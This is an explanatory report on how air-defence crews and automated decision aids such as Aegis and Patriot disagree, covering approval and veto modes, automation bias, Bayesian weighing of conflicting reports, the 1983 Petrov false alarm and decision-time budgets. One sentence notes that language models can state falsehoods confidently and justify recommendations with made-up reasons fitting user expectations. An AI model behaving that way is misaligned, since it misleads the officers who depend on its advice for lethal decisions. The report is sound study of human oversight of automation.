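# When Commanders and AI Decision-Support Systems Disagree in Time-Critical Military Engagements

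## How an air-defence engagement is decided and what the automated adviser does

Air and missile defence means finding hostile aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones and destroying them before they reach their targets. Crews on warships and in ground batteries use a decision-support system, which is software that interprets sensor data and recommends an identification, a target or an action to a person who decides. The US Navy's main example is Aegis, which joins a ship's radar, computers and missiles into one system. The US Army's is Patriot, a ground-based combination of radar, control station and launchers. Design work on both dates back to the late 1960s, and both are still in service.

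A crew and its software sometimes disagree about what an object is. The crew may take an approaching aircraft for an airliner while the display marks it as hostile, or the other way round, and the crew may have only seconds or minutes to decide. Either the crew or the software can be wrong. The crew could kill friendly forces or civilians if they fire by mistake, or lose their ship if they wrongly hold fire.

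### From radar echo to launch

The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) divides the process into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. The other services describe much the same process in different terms. In this report, an engagement runs from the decision to attack until the weapon hits, misses or is cancelled, so much of the process takes place before the engagement begins.

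Suppose that a ship's radar detects a distant object approaching. This detection is almost entirely automated. The Aegis radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and can handle more than 100 targets. In *Trust in the Machine*, the naval officer Montgomery (2019) describes how, before a deployment, the crew collects the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet in the region and enters them into the system. The system also directs the radar to concentrate on particular sectors. Turbulent air and clutter from a coastline can still make a radar report contacts that do not exist, or miss ones that do.

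The software then opens a track, its running record of the object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. After that, most of the crew works with the track and never sees the object itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an Aegis setting that deletes tracks matching preset criteria for false returns such as weather. Track data can also come from sensors other than the crew's own radar. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) explains that the Army's newer command network, IBCS, links sensors and launchers that used to work as separate systems.

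The next step is identification, where many of the problems start. It includes working out what type of object the track is, whether it is real or a decoy, and whose side it is on. The software can compare the track's location, speed and electronic emissions with stored criteria, and it can use identification friend or foe (IFF). IFF is a radio system in which equipment on the ship or at the battery sends a coded question and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a code. Military aircraft and airliners answer in different modes. A valid military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the equipment at either end may have failed.

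The services know this, but they still count the lack of a correct IFF reply against an aircraft. In a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the Navy warned crews that their IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning and advised them to send friendly aircraft to the contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, crews were to assume the contact was an enemy. The U.S. Army likewise lists failure to give a friendly code among the conditions that may justify declaring an aircraft hostile, along with attacking a defended asset or appearing to be in an attack posture. For ballistic missiles, the decision to declare a target hostile depends largely on its flight path.

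At this stage, a person can add information from outside the track, such as a radio call to the aircraft, a visual sighting, a report from another unit, or a sense of what normal traffic looks like there. Commanders also publish airspace rules in advance, so an aircraft's route, height, heading and timing can count for or against it. The highest headquarters able to manage the fight normally keeps the power to assign an identity, though short-range units often hold it themselves.

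The software then ranks the threat. It estimates what the object is heading for and where and when it will strike, and pairs it with a launcher. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land is applied physics, and *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) singles out impact points as a kind of prediction that deserves more trust than most. An aircraft's target is harder to predict, because its course and speed do not reveal what the pilot intends. Commanders contribute to the ranking mostly through plans made beforehand, which list the bases, ports or units to protect first.

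The engagement authority, who may sit in the battery or several levels above it, then decides whether to fire. The crew must ask for permission under centralised control, while under decentralised control a higher headquarters monitors the crew and intervenes only by exception. If a unit loses all communications, its commander takes full responsibility. The Army calls this "autonomous operations", a confusing term because it refers to a crew cut off from headquarters, not to how much the software does.

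After the order to fire, much of the work is automated again. Patriot's radar supports the missile in flight, and the U.S. Army manual *FM 44-100-2* (2000) lists the same radar's duties as ranging from detection and identification to missile guidance. Aegis ships also have a physical, keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the vertical launchers.

A crew that has second thoughts has a few orders available, and they do different things:

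- "Hold fire" is the emergency stop. Units cease firing and, if it is technically possible, prevent missiles already in the air from intercepting.
- "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence, but missiles in flight carry on to the target.
- "Engage hold" prevents Patriot, or the Army's high-altitude THAAD system, from automatically engaging one particular track. Missiles in flight carry on here too.

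So only the first of these can save an aircraft after the missile has launched, and only if the weapon allows the crew to stop the missile in flight. A shoulder-fired Stinger, for example, guides itself after launch, so the crew cannot call it back. After the missile hits or misses, the crew and the system assess the result and, if time allows, shoot again.

### Permission to fire

Rules of engagement are the orders that state when and against what a force may use its weapons. In air defence they include the identification criteria described above and a setting called the weapons control status, which a commander declares for a given area and time. The U.S. Army defines three:

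| Status | What a unit may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a proper order from above |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Only tracks that it has identified as hostile under the rules |
| Weapons free | Any track that it has not positively identified as friendly |

The same disagreement between a crew and a system could have opposite consequences under weapons tight and weapons free, because the two rules treat an "unknown" track differently. Under weapons tight, the crew may not attack an unknown track unless the evidence is good enough to call it hostile, whereas under weapons free they may attack it unless there is positive evidence that it is friendly.

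Every set of rules of engagement includes the right of self-defence, as the U.S. Air Force also states in its doctrine, but whether that right covers defending others depends on further instructions. A captain who believes that a missile is coming at the ship does not need the status changed before firing. The legal permission to fire can therefore depend on the identification that is in dispute.

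### Approval mode and veto mode

Aegis and Patriot can each do more or less of this work, depending on how the crew sets them. Kahn and colleagues put the settings side by side, and they correspond closely:

| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot | Who starts the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the track; the user evaluates it and assigns an identity | Manual identification | Manual identification | Not a firing mode |
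| Assigns the identity itself | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines, singly or together | Automatic identification mode | Not a firing mode |
| Picks out threatening tracks for the user to engage | Auto SM doctrine (SM for Standard Missile) | Semiautomatic engagement mode | A person |
| Fires at threats that meet set parameters unless the user halts it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | The software |

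The third row is approval mode, in which the system makes a recommendation and fires only if a person agrees. Many writers call this "human in the loop". The fourth row is veto mode, often called "human on the loop", in which the system fires unless a person stops it in time.

A practical difference between approval mode and veto mode is what happens when the crew does nothing. If the crew is distracted, undecided or slow, the recommendation is rejected in approval mode, because no missile is launched, and accepted in veto mode. Approval mode therefore guards against mistaken shots but leaves the ship exposed to fast incoming missiles, and the reverse is true of veto mode.

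Identification and firing are separate settings, so a crew can work in approval mode while the software identifies the targets. The crew's approval then adds little unless the person giving it has the time and means to check the identification. In some of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, crews confirmed the software's wrong identifications.

The Navy and the Army made different choices about automatic engagement with very similar equipment. Navy practice favours human decisions, and Montgomery describes how the Navy deliberately inserts a break before any Aegis launch. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whose crews may have very little time against a ballistic missile.

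### An identification, a recommendation to fire, a plan

The system can give several kinds of advice, and each leads to a different kind of disagreement. The simplest is an identification, such as "this track is a cruise missile". This is a factual claim that the crew may not be able to check in time, but investigators can usually establish afterwards whether it was correct.

A recommendation to fire contains more than an identification. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, built around a study that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the organisation, gives an example from ground combat. One system reports that a vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle. Another reports 85% confidence that it is an enemy tank and a threat, and that long-range artillery is the best response. The second output combines identity, danger and choice of weapon in one proposal,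 which the commander can only approve or reject. An officer might accept the identification but refuse the strike, perhaps because civilians are nearby, and a simple "no" would not record which part the officer rejected. Holland Michel worries that as systems merge more steps, the user is left with a single large judgement about whether to trust the machine at all.

The third kind of advice is a plan, or course of action, which sets out which forces do what, in what order and against which target. A plan may have no single right answer to check it against, even in hindsight. Products on the market tend to combine these kinds of advice. Probasco and colleagues reviewed mostly American systems and found the same tools sold for describing the situation, planning and predicting the outcome. Air-defence crews mainly deal with identifications and recommendations to fire, and almost all the combat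 evidence concerns those two.

### Written rules and learned rules

Aegis and Patriot developed as largely rule-based automation. On an Aegis ship, the crew loads "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules that set what the system does when a track has certain properties. Montgomery lists these properties as the track's position, course and speed, assigned identity, IFF reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. He counts this as a narrow form of artificial intelligence, whereas ARI, an advocacy group that wants the US Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, sharply distinguishes such code from modern machine learning. Under either label, people wrote the rules, so the same input gives the same output and an engineer can trace an error to its source.

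That advantage is easy to overstate, though. Aegis operators told Montgomery that they distrusted the automatic modes partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interacted. This evidence comes from interviews, not a survey, but it is plausible that a crew with a minute to decide could struggle to understand a rule that an engineer can reconstruct in an inquiry.

Developers train a machine-learning adviser on labelled examples instead of writing its rules. It scores a new object by its resemblance to those examples, so an object counts as a "missile" to the degree that it matches what carried that label in the training data. Such a model is typically weak when the setting changes. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that spots flooded buildings from above, which would not necessarily work well in Germany or Russia if it were trained on images of Houston,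 because the landscape looks different. They note that operators can sometimes see the decline in performance easily, though operators cannot count on this. ARI therefore overgeneralizes when it argues that a targeting model moved to a new theatre will produce confident wrong answers that neither operator nor system can flag at the time. An enemy who knows how the model works also has every reason to feed it misleading inputs.

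The lessons from Aegis and Patriot about the crew's position should carry over well to advisers that use neural networks. An operator facing a recommendation and a countdown is in much the same position whether the software uses rules or a neural network. With either kind of software, doing nothing in a given mode has the same effect, and the operator has the same problem of approving a label that they cannot check. Trouble with unfamiliar settings is not new either, since a review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that Patriot's protocols, displays and software were a poor fit for its mission in Iraq in 2003.

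Lessons about the errors themselves apply less well when a learned model replaces written rules. A crew can check written rules beforehand to see how the system will treat a slow, climbing aircraft that does not answer IFF. With a learned model, they can only find out by testing, which may miss the case that matters. The rules' accuracy record also does not show whether a learned adviser will be more or less accurate. A learned adviser could well be more accurate than the rules it replaces and still fail in cases where nobody expected it to.

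A doctrine statement acts only when its conditions are met, whereas a language model will usually answer almost any request. Writing in 2024 about early demonstrations, Probasco and colleagues worry that a language model's conversational manner encourages officers to treat it as a companion and to use it for tasks that nobody has tested. Since then, according to press reports that ARI cites, US forces have used Anthropic's model Claude within the Maven targeting system during the 2026 war with Iran. The record of Aegis and Patriot offers the least guidance on this use, which is selecting targets for attack rather than air defence.

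### How a disagreement can end

Whatever kind of software gives the advice, a crew that disagrees with it can finally follow it or reject it, and the advice can be right or wrong. That makes four outcomes:

| | Crew follows the system | Crew rejects the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | The software has corrected a human mistake | The crew has discarded good advice |
| **System wrong** | The crew has adopted the machine's mistake | The crew has caught the machine's mistake |

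Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice can each lead to a mistaken shot or a missed threat. Acting on a false "hostile" identification destroys a friendly aircraft, as in the Patriot cases, while acting on a false "friend" lets a missile through. Rejecting correct information can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded as climbing and giving a civilian IFF reply.

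Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to the bottom-left cell, where the crew follows wrong advice, which is called an error of commission. In an error of omission, people miss something because the system did not flag it. Errors of omission are not in the table because a crew that never notices the object has no disagreement to resolve. Algorithm aversion, which belongs to the top-right cell, means rejecting an automated recommendation that deserved to be followed. Kahn and colleagues call it a bias against the automation.

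Both definitions depend on how much trust the advice deserved when the crew received it, which the outcome alone does not establish. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100 under the conditions of the day, and a crew with no better information follows it on an occasion when it is wrong. The result may be a catastrophe, but the crew has not necessarily shown automation bias. If a crew overrules the same system on a hunch and turns out to be right, it has succeeded by luck.

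## Why a commander and a system reach different answers, and how to weigh them

Whether a crew should follow its system depends on how likely the track is to be hostile, given what the crew can know at the time, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A crew won't calculate this when a missile may be on its way, but commanders can do it beforehand, when they write the rules, and investigators can do it afterwards. It also helps to know what the disagreement is about, and there are at least four possibilities.

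### Four sources of disagreement

The officer and the software may have different evidence. Suppose a ship's system marks a slow, low track as hostile because it has not answered IFF. The officer, but not the software, has just received a radio call saying that a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder is returning from that direction. Or the radar may have recorded a change of height that the officer, busy with another track, has not seen. A crew may also lack evidence that other units have. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, one Patriot battery in Iraq in 2003 lacked the wider picture of the airspace because its communications equipment was still in transit. These disagreements are the easiest to settle, since somebody only has to pass on the missing fact.

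The commander and the system may also start from different base rates, meaning how common they take hostile objects to be among all the objects the crew sees, before any evidence about a particular one. For example, engineers might tune a battery's software for the first days of a war, when they expect waves of missiles. Two weeks later, the enemy has almost no missiles or aircraft left, and the officer knows that nearly every track is a returning friendly aircraft. The software classes a fast, descending track as a missile, while the officer takes it for a returning jet. The software need not store the base rate as a number. The engineers may have built it into how readily a rule marks a track as hostile.

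A commander and a system can interpret the same evidence differently even when they start from the same base rate. Suppose an aircraft leaves its airway, descends and turns towards a ship. The software's rules count each of these as a sign of attack, but the commander has watched this coast for a month and has seen pilots take the same shortcut to an airfield. They disagree about how strongly a descent points to an attack, which depends on how often attackers and harmless pilots each behave this way. Some of this uncertainty will remain however much data the crew has. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's throw in rock, paper, scissors.

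Finally, the commander and the system may agree on the facts but weigh the possible errors differently. Suppose both estimate a 30% chance that a track is hostile. The system recommends firing because it is configured to count any missile that gets through as a disaster. The commander can see that the track is heading for empty desert and might be an airliner with 200 people aboard. A better estimate of the probability would not necessarily settle this disagreement, because it is about what the crew should be willing to risk.

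A system that marks many tracks as hostile may be built to assume that hostile tracks are common, or to penalize missed threats heavily. A crew usually cannot tell which from the display, because the label looks the same in both cases.

### Combining two conflicting reports

Bayes's rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are probabilities in another form: if 1 track in 50 is hostile, the odds are 1 to 49. Each report then has a likelihood ratio, which is how often that report occurs for hostile tracks divided by how often it occurs for friendly ones. The rule is:

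posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds take both reports into account. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the reports are independent given the track's true identity. This means, for example, that when the system wrongly flags a friendly aircraft, the officer is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake.

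The crew also needs a decision threshold, the probability of hostility above which firing is the better choice. If *p* is the probability that the track is hostile, firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(wrong shot), and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × C(missed threat). Firing is therefore better when:

*p* > C(wrong shot) / [C(wrong shot) + C(missed threat)]

This version assumes that a shot at a hostile track always stops it. If the missile might miss, firing achieves less and the threshold rises.

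In an invented example, a system flags 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of friendly ones. An officer recognises 85% of hostile tracks and wrongly calls 10% of friendly ones hostile. The system flags a track as hostile, but the officer judges it friendly. Missing a threat is five times as bad as firing on a friendly track, so the threshold for firing is a probability of 1/(1 + 5), or 16.7%, that the track is hostile.

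The system's flag has a likelihood ratio of 95/2, or 47.5. The officer calls 15% of hostile tracks friendly and 90% of friendly tracks friendly, so the officer's report has a ratio of 15/90, or one sixth. Together they multiply the odds of hostility by about 7.9. Whether the crew should fire then depends on the base rate, as a count of 5,000 tracks shows:

| | 1 track in 50 is hostile | 1 track in 10 is hostile |
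|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 100 | 500 |
| Friendly tracks | 4,900 | 4,500 |
| Hostile tracks that the system flags | 95 | 475 |
| Friendly tracks that the system flags | 98 | 90 |
| Flagged hostile tracks that the officer calls friendly | about 14 | about 71 |
| Flagged friendly tracks that the officer calls friendly | about 88 | 81 |
| Chance that a disputed track is hostile | about 14% | about 47% |
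| Better choice at a threshold of 16.7% | Hold | Fire |

The system and the officer each have the same ability in both columns, and only what is flying differs.

The recommendation to hold fire in the left-hand column is a close call. It changes to a recommendation to fire once about 1 track in 41 is hostile, and no crew knows its base rate that precisely. It also changes if a missed threat is more than about 6.2 times as bad as a wrong shot, instead of five times. The recommendation to fire at 1 in 10 is much less sensitive to these assumptions, and would stay the same even if a missed threat were only slightly worse than a wrong shot.

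That recommendation is still uncomfortable, because at 47% a crew that fired on every disputed track would hit friendly aircraft more often than hostile ones. The rule still results in firing because it gives more weight to missing a hostile aircraft than to shooting a friendly one. A commander who finds this intolerable has probably given too little weight to shooting a friendly aircraft. The calculation also does not give legal permission to fire, since a 47% chance would hardly count as a hostile identification under weapons tight.

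The system's own record may mislead people about how far to trust a flag. When 1 track in 50 is hostile, a system that catches 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags only 2% of friendly ones will still be wrong about half the time it flags a track, because friendly tracks far outnumber hostile ones. If the officer agrees with the flag, the probability that the track is hostile rises to 89%. At the ratio over Iraq in 2003, roughly 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, the probability would be about 9% even with the officer's agreement, which is below the threshold.

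In the opposite disagreement, where the officer judges a track hostile and the system does not flag it, the chance that the track is hostile is under 1% at the lower base rate and under 5% at the higher one. The crew should hold fire in both cases. The officer's judgement would not justify a shot unless the crew believed that almost a third of all tracks were hostile. An officer can therefore be reliable enough to stop some of the system's shots without being reliable enough to start one against its advice. A rule that gives human judgement the same weight in both directions would ignore this difference.

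The example also shows that firing despite doubts is not always unwarranted deference to the system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) separates a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The paper likens the weak form to negligence and treats the strong form as unwarranted deference. An officer who thinks a track is friendly but fires because the system flagged it appears to fit the strong form, yet when 1 track in 10 is hostile, firing is the better choice given the probabilities.

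### How far people move towards an aid's answer

In practice, officers judge a track with the system's label already in front of them, rather than giving a separate "friendly" or "hostile" verdict for someone else to combine with the system's. Psychologists study such judgments with signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on noisy evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* separates two factors that determine how accurate these decisions are. Discriminability is how well the evidence distinguishes the two possibilities, and the criterion is how much evidence a person demands before answering "yes". Two officers who can tell friendly from hostile tracks equally well may still decide differently because one demands more evidence.

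Robinson and Sorkin applied this to automated aids in 1985 with their contingent criterion model. The aid labels a track first, and the person then chooses a criterion that depends on the label. The person should accept weaker evidence of hostility than usual after a "hostile" label and require stronger evidence after a "friendly" one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is the probability that the track is friendly, given the aid's label, divided by the probability that it is hostile, given the same label. The person should shift the criterion further when the aid is more reliable.

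Bayes's rule also shows how strong an officer's own evidence must be to justify overruling the system. In the invented example, 1 track in 50 is hostile and missing a threat is five times as bad as engaging a friendly track. An officer who sees the system's flag should then hold fire only if their own evidence favours "friendly" by about 5 to 1 or more. The officer's judgement is worth 6 to 1, which is just enough. If 1 track in 10 were hostile, the officer would need about 26 to 1, far more than their judgement provides. It may therefore be more useful for an officer to ask how sure they would have to be to overrule the system than to ask which of them is right.

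In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) tested how closely people come to this ideal. In three experiments with about 40 volunteers each, they showed people images made of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. The more common colour made up 52% of the dots. In some blocks of trials, an automated aid gave its answer first, and the experimenters truthfully told the volunteers that it was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence.

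In the first experiment, the aid raised the share of orange images that volunteers recognised from 82% to 90%, and lowered the share of blue images they wrongly called orange from 14% to 10%. The aid alone would have achieved about 93% and 7%, so the volunteers would have done better by copying it every time, and better still by combining its answers properly with their own. They did shift their criterion in the right direction after each of the aid's answers, but only about half as far as they should have according to the model.

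The volunteers also seem to have ignored the aid's strength numbers. The second experiment left the numbers out, and the volunteers did just as well. The third brought the numbers back and awarded or deducted points for each answer, but performance did not clearly improve. A simple rule could have helped, such as deferring to the aid when its number was high and overruling it when the number was low.

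The volunteers might instead have deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, whatever they had seen in the image, and this would explain the results about as well. For an air-defence crew, it would be much worse than shifting the criterion too little, because an officer would overrule the system as often when their own evidence was weak as when it was strong. An officer whose criterion shifts too little still overrules it mainly on strong evidence. Bartlett and McCarley favour the criterion account because the alternative requires people to differ greatly in how often they defer, but they could not tell from their data which account was right.

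People are similarly inefficient in less artificial tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the finding in security screening, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people combined their judgements with an aid's about as poorly as the least efficient models predicted. Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* suggests that changing the display may not be enough to fix the problem. None of these volunteers had to decide whether to shoot down an aircraft, and in the dot experiments both kinds of error counted equally. The results make it doubtful that people instinctively weigh an aid's advice correctly, but they do not establish that a military crew will also give it too little weight, and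 some Patriot crews clearly gave their system too much.

### When the numbers mislead

The multiplication in Bayes's rule gives the wrong answer when both judgements rest on the same faulty sensor. Suppose a radar fault gives a friendly jet the wrong height. The system flags the jet as hostile because of that height, and the officer sees the same height on the display and agrees. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. Suppose the officer wrongly agrees with the system on 60% of the friendly tracks it misflags, instead of 10%. If 1 track in 50 is hostile, a track they both call hostile has a 58% chance of being hostile, compared with 89% under the simple calculation.

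The shared fault also changes how to weigh a disagreement. The officer now clears only 40% of the friendly tracks that the system wrongly flags, so the officer's judgment of "friendly" is weaker evidence that the track is friendly. The chance that a disputed track is hostile rises from 14% to 27%, and the better choice changes from holding to firing. A crew that does not know about the shared fault would still calculate 14% and hold fire, even if its arithmetic were correct.

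Shared sources are common in military data. Probasco and colleagues warn that one platform can flood the data stream from a single sensor in one area, leading both people and computers to rely too heavily on it. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a source that could not have failed in the same way, such as a radio call or a visual sighting. Another officer looking at the same track on another screen adds much less.

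A displayed confidence figure can mislead an officer even when the sensor works. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the tracks it labels "90% hostile" should be hostile. But calibration holds only for a particular mix of traffic. If engineers tested the system from the example on a range where half the tracks were hostile, a flag would mean a 98% chance of hostility, and they could honestly program it to display that number. Where 1 track in 50 is hostile, the same flag means 49%. An officer who reads "98%" on the screen can't see that the figure depends on the test range's base rate.

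Probasco and colleagues suggest wording that makes this easier to notice. In their example, a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, rather than "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". An officer can then ask whether the past cases resemble the present one. Language models can also state false information confidently and justify a recommendation with made-up reasons that fit what the user expects. Such a reason should not count as a second piece of evidence.

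An enemy can also change the likelihood ratios on purpose. The 95% figure in the example applies to hostile aircraft that behave like those in the tests. Suppose the enemy learns what the system looks for and flies its aircraft along airline routes at airline speeds, so that the system flags only 30% of them. Suppose also that 1 track in 10 is hostile, and that the officer judges a track hostile but the system does not flag it. The probability that the track is hostile is under 5% with the old figures but about 40% with the new ones, which is well above the threshold. Once the enemy has adapted, the lack of a flag is almost no evidence that an aircraft is harmless. The crew may find this out only after an attack has succeeded, since militaries tend to have little data on the capabilities that an enemy takes most care to hide.

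### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of an officer disbelieving an automated warning comes from nuclear early warning, where the decision was whether to confirm an attack, not whether to shoot something down. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow where his staff monitored the satellites that watched for missile launches from the United States. His job was to evaluate the satellites' signals and report to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the general staff.

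An alarm sounded and a panel flashed the word for "launch". The system reported one Minuteman intercontinental missile from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more. Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the display gave the alert's reliability as "highest" and changed its message from a launch to a missile strike. He told The Washington Post (*'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'*, 1999) that the reports came so fast that an alert had already gone to the general staff automatically. He had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other, and a fellow officer was shouting at him to stay calm. Less than five minutes after the first alarm, he decided it was false and told his superiors.

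He gave several reasons over the years, some better than others. He stressed the number of missiles most. His briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. In Bayesian terms, the number was evidence of a false alarm, because a real attack was unlikely to involve only five missiles, while a malfunction could plausibly report that many.

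He also knew that the system was, in his word, "raw". Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department responsible for the system's algorithms and says he spent most of his time refining the software. The system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. This mattered because the more often a system raises false alarms, the weaker the evidence any one alarm provides.

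The ground radars detected no missiles, but this was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because they could not detect anything beyond the horizon and would have picked up real missiles some minutes after the satellites did. Petrov also told the BBC that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and that such a clear result made him suspicious. That is a good reason for suspicion only if real launches usually fail some of the checks, which Petrov might have known because he had worked on the software.

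The base rate probably deserved more weight than any of this. Surprise nuclear attacks are far rarer than malfunctions in new equipment. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system produced a false alarm with several missiles on 1 night in 1,000. Even if the satellites were certain to detect a real attack, the odds after such an alarm would be about 100 to 1 that it was false. If only 1 real attack in 20 would start with so few missiles, compared with half of all false alarms, the odds become 1,000 to 1. Nobody knows the true figures, and political tension that autumn made an attack more likely than usual. But even an alert with the highest reliability rating can be more likely false than true.

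Petrov did not reason in numbers like these. He described his decision as partly a guess, and thirty years later he put the odds that night at 50-50. His choice is defensible even at those odds. Confirming a false attack might have helped start a nuclear war, while dismissing a real one would have deprived the leadership of some minutes of warning before radar detected the missiles. Those minutes could have been vital, but starting a nuclear war by mistake would have been so much worse that the threshold for confirming an attack should be far above 50%.

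Sunlight probably caused the alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the geometry and finds that the satellite Cosmos 1382, the Malmstrom missile fields and the sun were in line at the time. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which detected missiles by the glow of their exhaust. As different clouds caught the light, the system counted more launches.

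The five reports all came from one satellite, and one unusual alignment probably produced them all, so they were not independent. An officer who treated each reported launch as further confirmation would have grown more certain of an attack that was not happening. The later fixes fit this explanation. The Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that the sun could not blind both at once. Engineers also rewrote the program meant to filter out such reflections.

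Sources disagree about how much Petrov's decision achieved. The BBC credits him with saving the world from potential nuclear disaster. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, argues that he had no part in any decision to launch, and that a higher centre would have compared the alert with other sensors before anything reached the political leadership. It also quotes a retired general as saying that the satellite system was still in trial operation and outside the control loop, and notes that Petrov's interviews vary, for instance on whether he was allowed to use what his monitor operators told him. The article is openly hostile to what it calls Western propaganda and relies heavily on that one general, but its point about the chain of command is hard to dismiss. Chatham House takes a middle position, saying that his call calmed a situation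 that could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the system to pass on a launch order.

Petrov's case supports letting people override automated warnings when they know something relevant that the software does not take into account. Petrov knew what kind of attack to expect and how unfinished his equipment was. The case is much weaker evidence of how often such overrides are right. An officer who dismissed every alert unread would also have been right that night, and on every other night of the Cold War when a Soviet satellite reported an American attack. No real attack ever came, so there was never a chance to see whether officers would wrongly dismiss a real warning. Petrov's main argument would have failed against an enemy that chose to begin with a few missiles, perhaps because it knew that Soviet officers expected hundreds.

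Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses the episode to argue that a human's judgment was better than the doctrine of the day, and that an AI system trained on that doctrine might have chosen to launch. Petrov was willing to doubt a machine he had been instructed to trust. But his belief that an attack would be massive was itself doctrine he had learned in briefings. A program could have applied the same belief, and a better program would have allowed for its own false alarms. The episode is good evidence against that particular system, but weaker evidence that no machine could have reached the right answer.

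Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have raised the alarm. He also had inside knowledge of his system's faults. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. An officer working with one may therefore lack the knowledge that made Petrov's doubt reasonable.

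An air-defence crew cannot simply copy Petrov. Hostile tracks in wartime are far more common than surprise nuclear attacks, so the base rate gives the crew much less reason to disbelieve an alarm. Petrov could also wait to see whether radar confirmed the alarm, and he knew after 23 minutes that he had been right, whereas a ship's crew that dismisses a real missile may be hit within seconds.

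## How time pressure changes a disagreement

The time a crew has to settle a disagreement depends mostly on distances, speeds and reaction times, so commanders can estimate it before a deployment. That time can be uncomfortably short even with a long-range radar.

### A time budget

Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second appears on a ship's radar 27 km away. The ship has to hit it at least 5 km out, and its interceptor averages 900 metres per second. Detection and launch take 18 seconds together. These are invented round numbers, but the method works for any others:

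1. The missile needs about 73 seconds to fly the 22 km from where it appears to the last acceptable point of interception.
2. The interceptor needs about 6 seconds to fly out 5 km, so it must leave the ship within about 68 seconds of the missile's appearance.
3. Detection and launch use up 18 of those seconds.
4. About 50 seconds remain for the decision.

As a formula:

decision time = (*R* − *r*) / *v* − *r* / *u* − *d*

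Here *R* is the distance at which the missile appears, *r* is the shortest acceptable interception distance, *v* and *u* are the speeds of the missile and the interceptor, and *d* is the time for detection and launch.

The missile's speed affects only the first term, so a faster missile shortens the decision time by a larger proportion than the flight time. Doubling the speed to 600 metres per second halves the flight time but leaves the crew only 13 seconds to decide, about a quarter of what it had. At 1,000 metres per second, the missile covers the 22 km in 22 seconds, but the ship needs almost 24 seconds to detect it, launch an interceptor and hit it, so even automatic fire would come too late. The ship would need earlier warning or faster equipment, or would have to accept a closer interception.

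A crew may also want time for a second shot in case the first one misses. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to recognise a miss and launch again. The second interceptor still has to leave by the 68-second mark, so the first must reach the missile by the 58-second mark, when the missile is almost 10 km away. The first interceptor needs about 11 seconds to fly that far, so the crew must launch it by about the 47-second mark. Detection and launch take up 18 of those seconds, which leaves the crew about 29 seconds to decide instead of 50.

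| Missile speed | Flight time from 27 km to 5 km | Decision time with one shot | Decision time with a second shot in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 73 s | 50 s | 29 s |
| 600 m/s | 37 s | 13 s | None |
| 1,000 m/s | 22 s | None | None |

To have a second chance to stop a real missile, the crew therefore gives up 21 seconds that it could have spent finding out whether the target is a missile. It could fire two interceptors at once instead, but that would use more ammunition and would not protect the people on board if the target is an airliner.

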